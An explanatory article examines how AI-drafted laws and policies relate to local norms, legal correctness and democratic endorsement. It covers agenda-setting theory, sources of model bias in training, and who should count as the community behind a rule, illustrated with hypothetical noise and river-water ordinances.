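# AI-drafted laws and policies: their fit with local norms and democratic judgement

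## What an AI-drafted rule is and what it means for it to fit a place

An AI-drafted rule is a law, regulation or policy whose content or wording came wholly or partly from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The system is usually a large language model ("model" for short), a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes and analyses text on request. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 13 of 36 member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, already use generative AI to draft policy documents or help draft them, based on answers covering 2023 and 2024. According to preliminary figures in *Implementing AI in parliaments*, from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world body of national parliaments, 88% of parliaments use AI in some form, often informally and without declaring it.

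Such counts combine very different uses. Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues (2024), in *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context*, mapped AI in the parliaments of at least 14 countries and the European Union and found only assistive uses, such as transcription, search and summary. Unlike a transcript of a debate, a proposed article may change what a law requires of people, and then it matters at what stage of making the rule the model's text was added.

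### From problem to enforcement

IE University's *Better Policymaking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* divides policymaking into a cycle of four stages. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) instead divides it into four ways of handling information: collecting it, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting from it. Dividing the work into seven steps makes it easier to see where values enter. Suppose a seaside town has a problem with noise at night and its council asks a model for help.

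Somebody must first define the problem. "Noise at night" could mean loud bars, visitors in rented flats or scooters at three in the morning, and each reading leads to a different rule. A model can sort more complaint letters and council minutes into groups than a team of people could read. The sorting already shapes the rule, because a complaint grouped under "other" seldom gets its own article in the text.

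Next the council chooses among options: closing hours, decibel limits, licences, mediation between neighbours, or no rule at all. A model can list these and give arguments for each, and other kinds of AI can estimate their effects. OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office is developing a system to find passages in draft laws that change compliance costs. People will still make the estimate wherever the costs look high. Palmirani and colleagues think that, of the uses they mapped, forecasting a bill's effects could influence parliamentary decisions the most.

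Wording comes third, and opinions differ on how well models do it. Fourie and colleagues think drafting is perhaps what models currently do best in policymaking. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes the private-law documents they produce as impressive but finds commercial models still limited at drafting law. Both judgements can be right if the models' strength is fluent prose, since an ordinance also has to work with the other laws in force. Legislatures and agencies in several countries have nevertheless tried drafting with models.

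During consultation, a chatbot can explain the draft in plain language, answer residents' questions and summarise their replies. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a set of tools called Ulysses to analyse citizens' comments on bills. At the amendment step, the French government uses a model to summarise legislative proposals and the growing number of amendments to them. A tool in the US House of Representatives shows how a bill would change current law, and was about 90% accurate at the end of 2024. A model can also write counter-proposals for a councillor who has no legal staff. This could reduce that councillor's disadvantage, but Palmirani and colleagues warn that parliamentary groups with more money for such tools could gain influence that voters did not give them.

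The members still vote on the rule, but models can forecast the vote. The British government's Parlex system uses past debates to predict how members of parliament will react to a proposal, and an official who sees the forecast may drop an option before anyone has debated it. Enforcement, the last step, has so far mostly used AI other than language models. In Italy's Lazio region, the OECD supported a trial in which a neural network learned from 5,000 hand-labelled restaurant reviews to detect signs of food poisoning and poor hygiene for inspectors to follow up. A language model could sort noise complaints in much the same way, but it would still depend on residents to file them.

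### Correcting a text and choosing its content

A clerk who asks a model for "a noise ordinance for our town" gets hours, fines and exemptions that nobody on the council picked. The draft therefore contains a judgement about whose sleep and whose evenings count for more. Asking a model to fix the grammar of a finished ordinance does not fully raise this question of values, because the hours, fines and exemptions stay the same.

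Fourie and colleagues apply this distinction to disclosure. They advise officials to state where and how they used a model, and to give more detail as its role moves from language and grammar to substance. They follow this advice in their own paper, which ends by disclosing that a model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, wrote the first version of a summary table and assisted in the final edit.

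Changes of wording are harder to separate from changes of content in legal texts than elsewhere. If a model changes "the officer may issue a fine" to "the officer shall issue a fine" for consistency, the officer can no longer let somebody off with a warning. If it replaces "unreasonable noise" with "noise above 55 decibels", a meter reading replaces the judgement of neighbours and magistrates. Both edits change the rule, though they look like tidying. A practical test is that the model has contributed content if its edit would require anyone to behave differently or would change who decides.

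### Norms, preferences and laws

A social norm is a shared expectation about behaviour that people enforce on one another without the state, through critical remarks, cold looks or withheld invitations. A preference is what one person wants, whether or not anybody else expects it. A law is a rule that an authorised body makes and that public officials and courts enforce. The three often differ. A resident may want to play music until 2 a.m. and be legally free to do so, but refrain because her neighbours would stop greeting her.

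Suppose the model's draft sets quiet hours from 10 p.m., with a fine for each breach and a telephone line for complaints. No court would find fault with the ordinance, because the council has the power to regulate noise, the fine stays below the national ceiling, and the clerk publishes the text as the law requires. But in August the whole town eats late and sits outdoors until midnight. By custom, people turn the music down at midnight, and earlier beside a house with a newborn or a death in the family. The ordinance fails in practice. Hardly anyone calls the line, apart from a few people who use it to settle old quarrels, and the police stop coming. The scooters, which were what most residents had complained about, are gone before an officer can measure their noise.

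The 10 p.m. limit need not reflect any view about the town. A model generates text piece by piece, using probabilities derived from its training text, so it tends towards wording that is common there. As Fourie and colleagues put it, what is absent from the training data is largely absent from the output. If most noise ordinances in the training text begin at ten, the model will probably draft ten, and a custom that nobody wrote down can't inform the draft unless somebody supplies it.

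### Three tests

The noise ordinance passes one test and fails others, so it helps to keep three of them apart.

A rule is legally correct if the body that made it had the power to do so and followed the required procedure, and if the text is consistent with the law in force and clear enough to apply. Palmirani and colleagues list reasons why a model can get this wrong. Its training text includes repealed acts as well as the acts that replaced them, and how often an act appears is a poor guide to whether it is valid. Some algorithms treat references such as "art. 3" and "art. 13" as similar even though the articles' contents are unrelated. Some rules come from the division of powers or an assembly's own procedure and are not written in any statute. Palmirani and colleagues therefore want developers to combine language models with explicit, hand-built representations of legal rules. Their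 December 2024 report does not measure how often these errors occur, so it is more useful as a list of errors to check for than as evidence of how current models perform.

Local fit is how well a rule matches the norms, conditions and institutions of the place where it applies. Conditions include whether the town has an officer on duty at night, for example. Fit comes in degrees, and a poor fit isn't a decisive objection to a rule, since people sometimes pass a law to end a bad custom. A council that does so should expect to need more enforcement and persuasion than one whose rule follows what residents already do.

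A rule has democratic endorsement when the people bound by it, or their representatives, accept it after a chance to examine and change it. If they had no time to read the text before voting, the rule lacks this endorsement, even if the vote is legally valid.

Any two of these can hold while the remaining one fails, as four versions of the town's ordinance show.

| Version of the ordinance | Legally correct | Fits the town | Endorsed |
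|---|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. limit, which the council passed unread | yes | no | no |
| 10 p.m. limit, which residents approved after debate and then did not keep | yes | no | yes |
| Midnight limit in line with custom, which the mayor issued by lawful decree | yes | yes | no |
| Midnight limit and a scooter ban, which a town meeting approved although only the national government may ban vehicles | no | yes | yes |

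The second version is possible because people can sincerely vote for a quieter town and still want their own late dinners. Each test also needs its own evidence. Lawyers can check a draft for correctness against written sources, and a model can help them. Fit depends on facts about a place, many of them unwritten, and becomes fully clear only once people live under the rule. Endorsement is an act by people or their representatives, so nothing in the text can establish it.

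Political theorists have a related set of terms for why people should accept a decision. Input legitimacy comes from who took part, throughput legitimacy from how the decision was made (for instance, whether the reasoning was open to view), and output legitimacy from how good the result is. Endorsement depends mainly on input and throughput, while local fit affects output, so a well-drafted rule from a closed process can be strong on output and weak on the other two.

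### Where a model's default values come from

Default values are the priorities a model shows when nobody has told it which to follow. They matter for drafting because a request for an ordinance almost never specifies everything.

Training text is the earliest source of a model's leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stances in open models' training documents with the models' own stances on eight policy issues. The skew in the documents correlated strongly with the stance of most base models (models before any later adjustment). Different collections of training text also leaned in very similar directions, so a government that switches supplier may get much the same starting point. Much of the world is thinly represented in these collections. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tested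 six models on Romanian bills, gives Romania as an example inside the European Union. Aoki (2024), in *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy*, describes a question-answering bot for marine policy that gave poorly resourced countries easier access to information but often favoured the perspectives of developed ones.

After this stage developers train the model further, usually on example answers and then on ratings, in which people or another model mark one of two answers as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the values a model expresses change during this training. They asked small open models 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics at successive points in training, and a separate model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The example answers had a large and early effect. When one model was trained on WildChat,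 a set of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of that training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial task instructions, it stayed about as neutral as before, and its probability of giving an answer that supported immigration rose by 0.15.

Training on ratings changed the model's values less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets, where the better and worse answers usually express nearly the same values, so the model has little to learn from comparing them. When they built pairs that did differ in values, training on the ratings did change the model's values. Even so, one rating method raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

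Ratings and examples come from particular people, and an imbalance among them can grow in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, such as supporters of the two main parties, gave different majority answers. They trained three small open models on mixtures in which one group's answers made up anything from 0% to 100%, and then computed an agreement score:

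agreement = (answers that match group 1) / (answers that match group 1 + answers that match group 2)

A model that mirrored a 70% mixture would score 0.7, so a score of 0.85 would mean training had amplified the imbalance by 0.15. All three models amplified the imbalance on every group comparison when their training had covered the test questions. The amplification largely disappeared when the models produced reasoning before answering.

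Undoing a preference proved harder than creating it. In one model, a second round of example answers in balanced proportions restored equal agreement from every starting point. Training on ratings needed a clear majority of opposing answers to do the same, and with some sequences of methods no mixture was enough. Smaller models that learned from a skewed model also adopted its preferences, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. The OECD notes that governments may favour open models that they can run themselves and adapt to local language and procedure, but a council's own training data may not remove the preferences such a model already has. However, Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they did not ask the models to draft a rule.

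AI companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI does this in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, instructions from OpenAI come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Most of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models chose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. This order is awkward for a town council, because the firm that sells it a drafting tool ranks above the clerk who types the request, and the clerk may never see the firm's instructions.

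Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a comparable document that it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* likewise distinguishes the company, the operators who build on its model and the end users. The written principles affect the model partly through the training already described. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text to produce training data and to rank responses. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that the model's behaviour might not always match the document, so the document is evidence of what the developer intended, and a council still has to look at the drafts.

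The user's instructions come last and are the only source the council fully controls. "Quiet hours begin at midnight in August, and the main problem is scooters" will produce a different ordinance from "write a noise ordinance", and there are more systematic ways to state such values. But the instruction covers only what its author thought of. It doesn't specify who may complain, whether the feast of the patron saint is exempt, or what happens to a bar owner on a third offence, so the model will fill these in from its defaults. Generation also involves chance, so two clerks who type the same request may get different answers.

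## Whether a draft written by a machine can become democratic law

Suppose the council adopts a noise ordinance whose hours and fines came from a model's defaults. Some theorists think a law needs more than a vote to be democratic. A common defence of the ordinance is that it is as democratic as any other, because elected members voted for it and members seldom write their own bills anyway. The defence describes how legislatures work fairly well, but it assumes that a vote establishes more than it does.

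### The argument that authorship does not matter

Sanders and Schneier (2025) make this argument about the United States in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*. Lobbyists already give lawmakers free research and draft paragraphs. Researchers who compared state bills found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. One person interviewed for Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* said that 20-year-old interns write much legislation and that AI might do better than some of them.

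Sanders and Schneier conclude that the risks of AI-written law are "not dramatically different" from those people live with today. A model's draft may serve the wrong goal or favour one group, but so may a human's. In 2023 the councillors of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it, and Sanders and Schneier doubt that knowing would have changed the result. But Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* argues that the sponsor should have disclosed ChatGPT's role before the vote. This seems inconsistent with the view that authorship is irrelevant, since disclosure would have little point if it could not affect anyone's decision.

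In *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*, Bresciani and Palmirani (2024) argue on constitutional grounds that a machine can, in principle, do the drafting, searching and translating that parliaments already give to politically neutral civil servants. This work hardly affects members' discretion, whoever does it. They call AI "assistive" as long as the legal rules leave the decision to a human, and "decision-making" once a legal rule allows its output to bind people without human intervention. By this test, even a member who always follows the AI's suggestions makes a political choice, because she remains legally free to reject them.

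The test is easy to apply, but it relies on a freedom the member may never use. The comparison with lobbyists also sets a low standard, because it shows at most that AI-drafted rules are no worse than a practice many voters dislike. And a council can ask a lobbyist to say who pays her, or its own lawyer to explain why the fine is 200 euros, and hold either accountable for the answer.

### What a majority for a draft shows

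If authority comes from the vote, it matters what a yes vote means. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which one person or body, the agenda setter, chooses the only proposal and everyone else can only vote yes or no. In their case, a local bureau proposes a level of public spending to residents.

If the residents reject the proposal, spending goes to a fall-back level, such as last year's budget or zero, which the law fixes and the setter can't change. Each voter has an ideal level and likes a proposal less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. She votes yes if she likes the proposal at least as much as the fall-back. The setter wants as large a budget as possible and knows what the voters want. She therefore solves this problem:

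choose the largest E for which at least half of the voters like E at least as much as the fall-back

Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote with full turnout and no vote trading.

Suppose the seaside town now spends 20,000 euros a year on night patrols, and its five councillors would ideally spend 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000. The median councillor wants 50. Suppose also that preferences are symmetric, so that 10 too much is as bad as 10 too little. For the median councillor the present 20 is 30 too low, so she will accept anything up to 30 too high, which is 80. The two councillors who want 60 and 70 also prefer 80 to 20, and the proposal passes by three votes to two. With a median ideal m and a fall-back q below it, the highest figure that passes is:

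2m − q = (2 × 50) − 20 = 80

The councillors approve the figure of 80 because the only alternative on offer is 20. Four of the five would vote for 50 over 80, and all five would prefer 70 to 80.

The setter gains more when the fall-back is worse. If the town already spent 40, nothing above 60 would pass, but if it spent nothing, the setter could get 100. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, and if it is bad enough, they will approve a new bridge even if every voter would prefer a cheaper one. They saw a possible test in Oregon, where the fall-back for a school district's budget depended on its tax base in 1916. Their model predicts that districts with a low base in 1916 would later spend more, other things being equal. It also implies that a legislature that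 sets every programme's fall-back to zero to force a review may strengthen the agencies it wants to restrain.

A majority vote for a draft therefore shows that most members prefer it to the fall-back, not that it matches what they want. A council that has no noise ordinance and hears from many residents who can't sleep would probably pass either a 10 p.m. or a midnight limit. With an AI-drafted rule, the agenda setter is usually the official who submits the text, and the model has no budget of its own to enlarge. But if the official submits the first output unchanged, the model's default values determine where the proposal falls within the range that would pass, and a yes-or-no vote will not correct it.

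Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know what the proposal contains. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, dropped that assumption. His voters know the present policy but are unsure what the proposal contains and what the setter wants. Under some conditions, any uncertainty of this kind leaves them with a choice between the present policy and the setter's favourite. If councillors haven't read a 60-page draft and can't tell whether it provides for 55 or 95, a setter who likes 95 has no reason to propose 80 instead.

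Lupia also shows how voters can recover some influence without reading everything. They can rely on an endorsement from someone they know to be reliable, who only has to tell them whether the proposal lies above or below the present policy. When putting a proposal forward takes money or effort, voters can also infer that the setter wants a substantial change, because a small one would not be worth it to her. If models make drafting take very little effort, councillors can infer less from the existence of a draft.

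### What the right to amend changes

If any councillor may propose a different figure, someone can move to replace 80 with 50. The amendment wins by four votes to one, and 50 then beats the present 20 by the same margin. Squintani's *Models of Elections* summarises a related 1989 result by David Baron and John Ferejohn, in which legislators divide a fixed sum of money. The proposer still takes the largest share, but her advantage is smaller when others may amend. Romer and Rosenthal caution that legislatures offer more chances than referendums to form coalitions and produce new alternatives. For an ordinary town council, 80 is therefore closer to a worst case than to a likely outcome.

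The right to amend protects the majority less if one person controls the later proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a legislature that votes several times. One person makes every proposal and can adapt each one to the previous result, and the voters think ahead and know what she will do next. In a version of the paper's example set in the council, D is the present ordinance, A, B and C are possible replacements, and only the mayor, who has no vote, may make proposals.

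| | Likes most | Second | Third | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | A | B | C | D |
| Councillor 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Councillor 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Councillor 3 | C | D | A | B |

With three rounds of voting, the mayor proposes C, then B, then A, and each proposal passes. In the last round the choice is between A and B, and councillors 1 and 3 prefer A. In the second round, if the council rejected B, the mayor would propose it again in the last round and win, so the council is in effect already choosing between A and B. The same is true in the first round, because if the council rejected C, the mayor would still have time to move the council from D to C and then to B. The town ends up with A, although all three councillors prefer the old ordinance.

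Ali and colleagues prove that a setter with enough rounds always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. When voters judge policies by their distance from an ideal point, this condition almost always holds for policies with three or more dimensions. It also holds whenever the setter can add payments to a proposal, in which case three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. A noise ordinance with hours, fines, exemptions and a patrol budget has four dimensions. If a policy is one dimension short, the setter can add an issue that everyone regards as settled.

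This theorem assumes perfectly informed players, and two of its other assumptions suggest ways to limit the setter's power. It assumes a deadline, and earlier work found that the setter has much less power when a legislature can reopen the matter indefinitely. It also assumes that only the setter can make proposals. A model that writes a new package overnight after each vote would help a mayor who has that monopoly, but it would also help the mayor's opponents if every council member could propose a draft.

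### Reasons that somebody can defend

Deliberative theorists think that even a fair vote with open amendments is not enough to make a law legitimate. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *Between Facts and Norms* that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly conducted discussion (who counts as a citizen here is disputed). On this view, the council must also give residents its reasons, and someone must be there to answer their objections.

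Cristina Lafont develops the point in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She objects to arrangements that require citizens to defer blindly, obeying decisions whose reasons they can neither examine nor influence. These include rule by experts and proposals to let small assemblies chosen by lot decide for everyone else. Such shortcuts may produce a better policy on paper without changing the minds of the citizens who must live by it. The town's 10 p.m. limit could be excellent for public health and still fail because nobody had persuaded the people on the terraces.

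John Danaher applied a similar concern to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He assumed that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. He argued that relying on algorithms makes both harder and so threatens legitimacy, even when the decisions are good. He considered resisting such systems, which would give up their benefits, and accommodating them, for instance through human review. He expected neither to succeed without serious drawbacks.

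In *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, Zaghouani (2026) makes a less restrictive version of the objection. He accepts using models for summaries, translation and synthesis, but insists that legitimacy depends on accountable human decisions. He worries about persuasive text with no accountable source, and wants users to be able to trace each output to the passages it came from.

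Defenders of machine drafting can reply that a legislator can adopt a reason wherever it came from. If the draft's preamble justifies the 10 p.m. limit as protecting shift workers' sleep, a councillor can find out how many shift workers live in the centre, decide that the reason is good and defend it at a public meeting. It is then her reason, and residents can vote her out over it. Bresciani and Palmirani add that human experts can be opaque too. Members often can't check an expert's opinion themselves, yet parliaments keep asking for expert opinions. Italy's Constitutional Court even requires the legislature to consider the state of scientific knowledge when making vaccination compulsory.

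The reason a model gives for a rule may have had no part in producing it. The 10 p.m. limit may be in the draft because it is common in other ordinances, but if the clerk asks why it is there, the model can still write a fluent justification about shift workers. Human drafters also find reasons afterwards, and a justification can be sound whatever its history. A better test of whether the councillor has made the reason her own is what she does if it proves false. If there turn out to be no shift workers in the centre and she keeps the limit without giving another reason, she was only repeating the reason in the preamble.

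Bresciani and Palmirani accept that their comparison with experts has a limit. When a human expert testifies, other experts can dispute the testimony in public. When a system extracts a pattern from more data than any person could process, members can only accept or reject the result, which Bresciani and Palmirani compare to accepting a religious truth. The members are then in much the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's voters, except that they must accept or reject a reason. Bresciani and Palmirani recommend special caution with such systems and more research on how to make them explain their results, even if only experts could then discuss the explanations.

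### More drafts than anyone can examine

The reply also assumes that somebody has time to examine the draft. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) argues that this assumption is failing in the US Congress, because models produce text quickly while the number of experts stays roughly the same. It adds that when expert drafters turn an idea into a bill, they ask what its sponsor means, and the idea changes along the way. A sponsor who gets finished text from a model skips most of that conversation, which is a loss even if the text has no errors.

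The office that drafts bills for the US House of Representatives had 78 attorneys and received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress, or about 23 requests per attorney each month. These figures come from The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which summarises an investigation by Politico. Someone who has advised the office told Politico that its lawyers now spend more time fixing AI-drafted bills than it would take to write them from scratch.

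These figures are better evidence of strain on the office than of a flood of requests. Politico cited a 72% rise in requests over the first 60 days of this Congress, but the rise over 13 months was 5.7%. Nobody has published how many of the requests came with AI-written text. Most of the extra work may come from the time each draft takes. Warren Burke, who heads the office, testified in March that outside text, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes much longer to revise, and that he expected AI to add to the workload. Politico also found no wholly AI-written bill that either chamber had voted on.

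Legislatures can protect themselves to some extent by not taking up drafts. Schneier on Security notes that drafting rarely holds up a law, because members need far more time to bargain and agree, so most surplus drafts would wait. But somebody has to choose which drafts get a hearing, and that choice matters more as the queue grows, so the surplus could strengthen committee chairs and party leaders. Amendments are harder to ignore where the rules require a vote on each one. Bresciani and Palmirani warn that members could use models to generate huge numbers of amendments as obstruction, and they mention that an Italian senator, Roberto Calderoli, has already used an automatic generator for this.

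A single bill can also contain too much to examine. Sanders and Schneier expect models to make laws more detailed, since a model can write separate provisions for very many special cases. They also see a demand for such detail. One study found that significant US laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. More detail leaves officials less discretion, which may please legislators. It also creates more places to hide what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", small loopholes that a reader may not notice until they take effect.

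Sanders and Schneier think models could also help members examine bills, by answering questions about how a bill would affect a member's district or by searching it for loopholes. That would be faster, but the member would be relying on a model to check a model's work, which helps little if both have the same gaps. She would do better to use the tool to find passages to read herself, or to ask a drafter who knows the subject. Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* quotes a critic, Schmitz, who regards tools for sorting, summarising and drafting as patches and sees no systematic thought about their long-term effect on public participation.

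### Whether better results justify machine drafting

Some theorists value democracy partly because it tends to reach good decisions, which suggests a different case for machine help. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argues that a large and varied group can decide better than a few clever people, because in discussion people with different experience notice options and mistakes that a uniform group would miss. Majority voting then cancels out many individual errors. A model could help if it raised points that no councillor had thought of. Landemore has also suggested that AI could help very large groups deliberate, for example by translating and summarising what people say.

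Some of the benefits are ordinary, such as catching drafting errors. Sanders and Schneier give the example of an insurance bill that lists the same types of disaster many times but omits one of them once. A model can spot the omission. In 2015 a four-word error nearly brought down the US Affordable Care Act, whose collapse would have put the health cover of more than 7 million people at risk. Bresciani and Palmirani argue that parliaments also have a constitutional reason to want help from AI, because clear laws make people's legal position more certain, and better forecasts of a law's effects help a parliament avoid restricting rights more than necessary.

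But Landemore's argument depends on differences between the participants, which widespread use of the same model could reduce. The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, shows why this matters. Suppose a question has a right answer and each person independently has a 60% chance of finding it. A majority of three people will be right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. If all 101 copy one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right 60% of the time. Real councillors fall between these two cases, since they also read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties. But a council whose members all start from the same draft loses part of the advantage Landemore claims for it.

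Critics question Landemore's argument even without AI. The mathematician Abigail Thompson disputed a theorem Landemore relies on, that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones, and denied that its mathematics supports conclusions about politics. The philosopher David Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters but denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to rule. A doctor may be right about a patient's diet without having any authority to order it, and a model that drafted better ordinances than any council would likewise not gain the authority to impose them.

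Both the theorem and the comparison with the doctor also assume that there is a right answer. Some questions about a noise ordinance have one, such as whether it cites an act that is still in force. On those questions, a council can check how often a model has been right and decide how far to rely on it. No such record exists for how much a baker's sleep should count against a bar owner's income in August.

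## Which community's norms should govern a draft

The baker and the bar owner vote in the same town, but many rules also affect people who live elsewhere and have their own norms. A council that wants a draft to fit local norms must then decide whose norms count as local.

Suppose another town lies on a river that carries about 1,000 litres of water a second in August, and the council asks a model to draft a rule on who may draw from it. The draft lets the town's gardens, dairies and campsite take 700 litres a second between them, which leaves 300 for the valley downstream, where rice growers need about 500. The town has 6,000 adults and the valley 4,000. By custom, the town's oldest fields get water first, whereas the valley's growers take turns and all take less in a dry year.

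In political philosophy, the boundary problem is how to choose who belongs to the group that makes a decision. A vote can't solve it, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote. Philosophers have mostly written about the right to vote, but a draft raises a milder version of the problem, since a council can keep the vote to itself and still tell the model to respect the valley's customs.

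### Residents of the place that passes the law

In most legal systems, the community behind a law is the jurisdiction that enacts it. The best argument for this is that a town's residents will have to obey its rules, so they should make those rules as political equals and be able to vote out the councillors if a rule turns out badly. A jurisdiction's boundary is also easy to find on a map.

But the river continues past the town's boundary. Suppose 70% of the town's adults support the draft and only 10% of the valley's do. The draft passes in the town with 4,200 votes out of 6,000, but it would fail with 4,600 out of 10,000 if everyone who lives along the river voted. Fung and Gray, in their introduction to a volume on affected interests, describe people in the growers' position, who feel that they should have a say but have no democratic way to protect their interests in a democracy organised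 by territory.

### Everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, people should have influence over decisions that affect their interests. Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that the principle's appeal comes from a basic intuition about what democracy is good for. People want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

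It is much harder to say where the affected group ends. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin points out that whom a decision affects depends on which option wins. A limit of 300 litres would mainly hurt the town's gardeners, a limit of 700 would hurt the rice growers, and a plan to pipe water over the hills would affect another valley as well. But which option wins depends on who votes, so nobody can list the affected people beforehand. Goodin would include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and he accepts that this would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. Some critics agree that this is the only coherent reading and conclude that the principle can't draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin argues that even an ideal democracy with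 no limit on who may vote should limit what they may vote on.

The principle can also leave people out. A retired teacher in the town with her own well has almost nothing at stake in the river, so on a strict reading she gets no vote, even though her taxes pay the water inspector.

Because some people have more at stake than others, equal votes may not be the right answer either. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways to weight them. One is to make each person's vote proportional to how much the decision affects her. If an adult in the valley has three times as much at stake as an adult in the town, support for the draft falls from 46% to 30%:

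(4,200 × 1 + 400 × 3) / (6,000 × 1 + 4,000 × 3) = 5,400 / 18,000 = 30%

Another proposal, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide freely among decisions. A rice grower could use most of hers on water, and the teacher could keep hers for the school budget. Nobody has to measure the stakes, as they would with proportional votes. The pool where the valley's children learn to swim, unlike a rice harvest, has no price to measure it by. If a model estimates the stakes for proportional votes, its default values will influence how much that pool counts.

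### Everyone the rule binds

The all-subjected principle limits the group to people who must obey the rule. The best argument for it is that officials can enforce a law, unlike other things that affect us. A baker who loses customers to a better baker is worse off, but nobody has ordered her to do anything. A council that threatens people with fines owes them a justification that it doesn't owe to everyone who feels the rule's side effects.

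In the town, this principle includes some people who aren't on the electoral roll, such as a foreign seasonal worker who waters the plots and may be fined. As Goodin notes in a 2007 paper, it would also include foreigners abroad whom a country's laws bind. But at first sight it leaves out the rice growers, since the town's rule doesn't forbid them anything.

The growers could reply that the rule does use force against them, because the police would stop them if they walked upstream and shut the town's pumps. Some philosophers make a similar argument about border controls, which coerce people who have no vote in the country that runs them. The reply is plausible, but accepting it gives up much of the principle's advantage. Most rules that allocate a scarce good keep somebody away from it by force, so the group bound by a rule again becomes nearly as large as the group it affects.

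### The smallest unit that can do the job

Subsidiarity is the principle that the smallest unit able to deal with a problem should deal with it. The European Union's treaty contains a version of this principle. In areas outside its exclusive powers, the Union acts only when member states can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves. One argument for subsidiarity is that people nearby know more about local conditions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives another argument, that small units can try different arrangements in parallel, so failures stay local and others can copy the successes.

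The town can't manage the river alone, so the smallest competent unit is the river basin, which includes both the town and the valley. But people who disagree about the river will also disagree about who is competent. A basin authority may not exist, and if the river crosses a national border, there may be nobody with the power to create one. A basin-wide majority could also be unfair to the town. If the valley had 12,000 adults instead of 4,000, its residents could vote to keep nearly all the water for rice.

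The table shows whom each principle would include.

| | Enacting jurisdiction | Everyone affected | Everyone bound | River basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town resident with a vegetable plot | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Town resident with her own well | yes | barely | yes | yes |
| Foreign seasonal worker in the town | no | yes | yes | depends on its voting rules |
| Rice grower in the valley | no | yes | disputed | yes |
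| Shopper in a distant city who buys the rice | no | slightly | no | no |

A council can apply different principles to different parts of a rule. A basin authority, or an agreement between the two places, could set the town's total at 500 litres a second. The town could then divide that water according to the age of the fields, while the valley went on taking turns. Local custom is mostly about how to share the water, whereas most of the harm to outsiders comes from the total taken. The council could therefore give the model the total as a fixed limit and ask it to draft only the sharing rules.

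### Disagreement inside one community

A town's water-sharing rules have to fit residents who disagree. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that an AI system can reflect majority values and still place serious burdens on minorities. If 5,400 adults want water for lawns and swimming pools and 600 make their living from market gardens, a draft that follows the majority could ruin the gardeners. Averaging residents' preferences is no safer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training a model on average preferences, though often described as democratic, erases legitimate differences between groups. Some disputes also have no sensible midpoint. A compromise between watering the oldest fields first and taking turns might seem fair to nobody.

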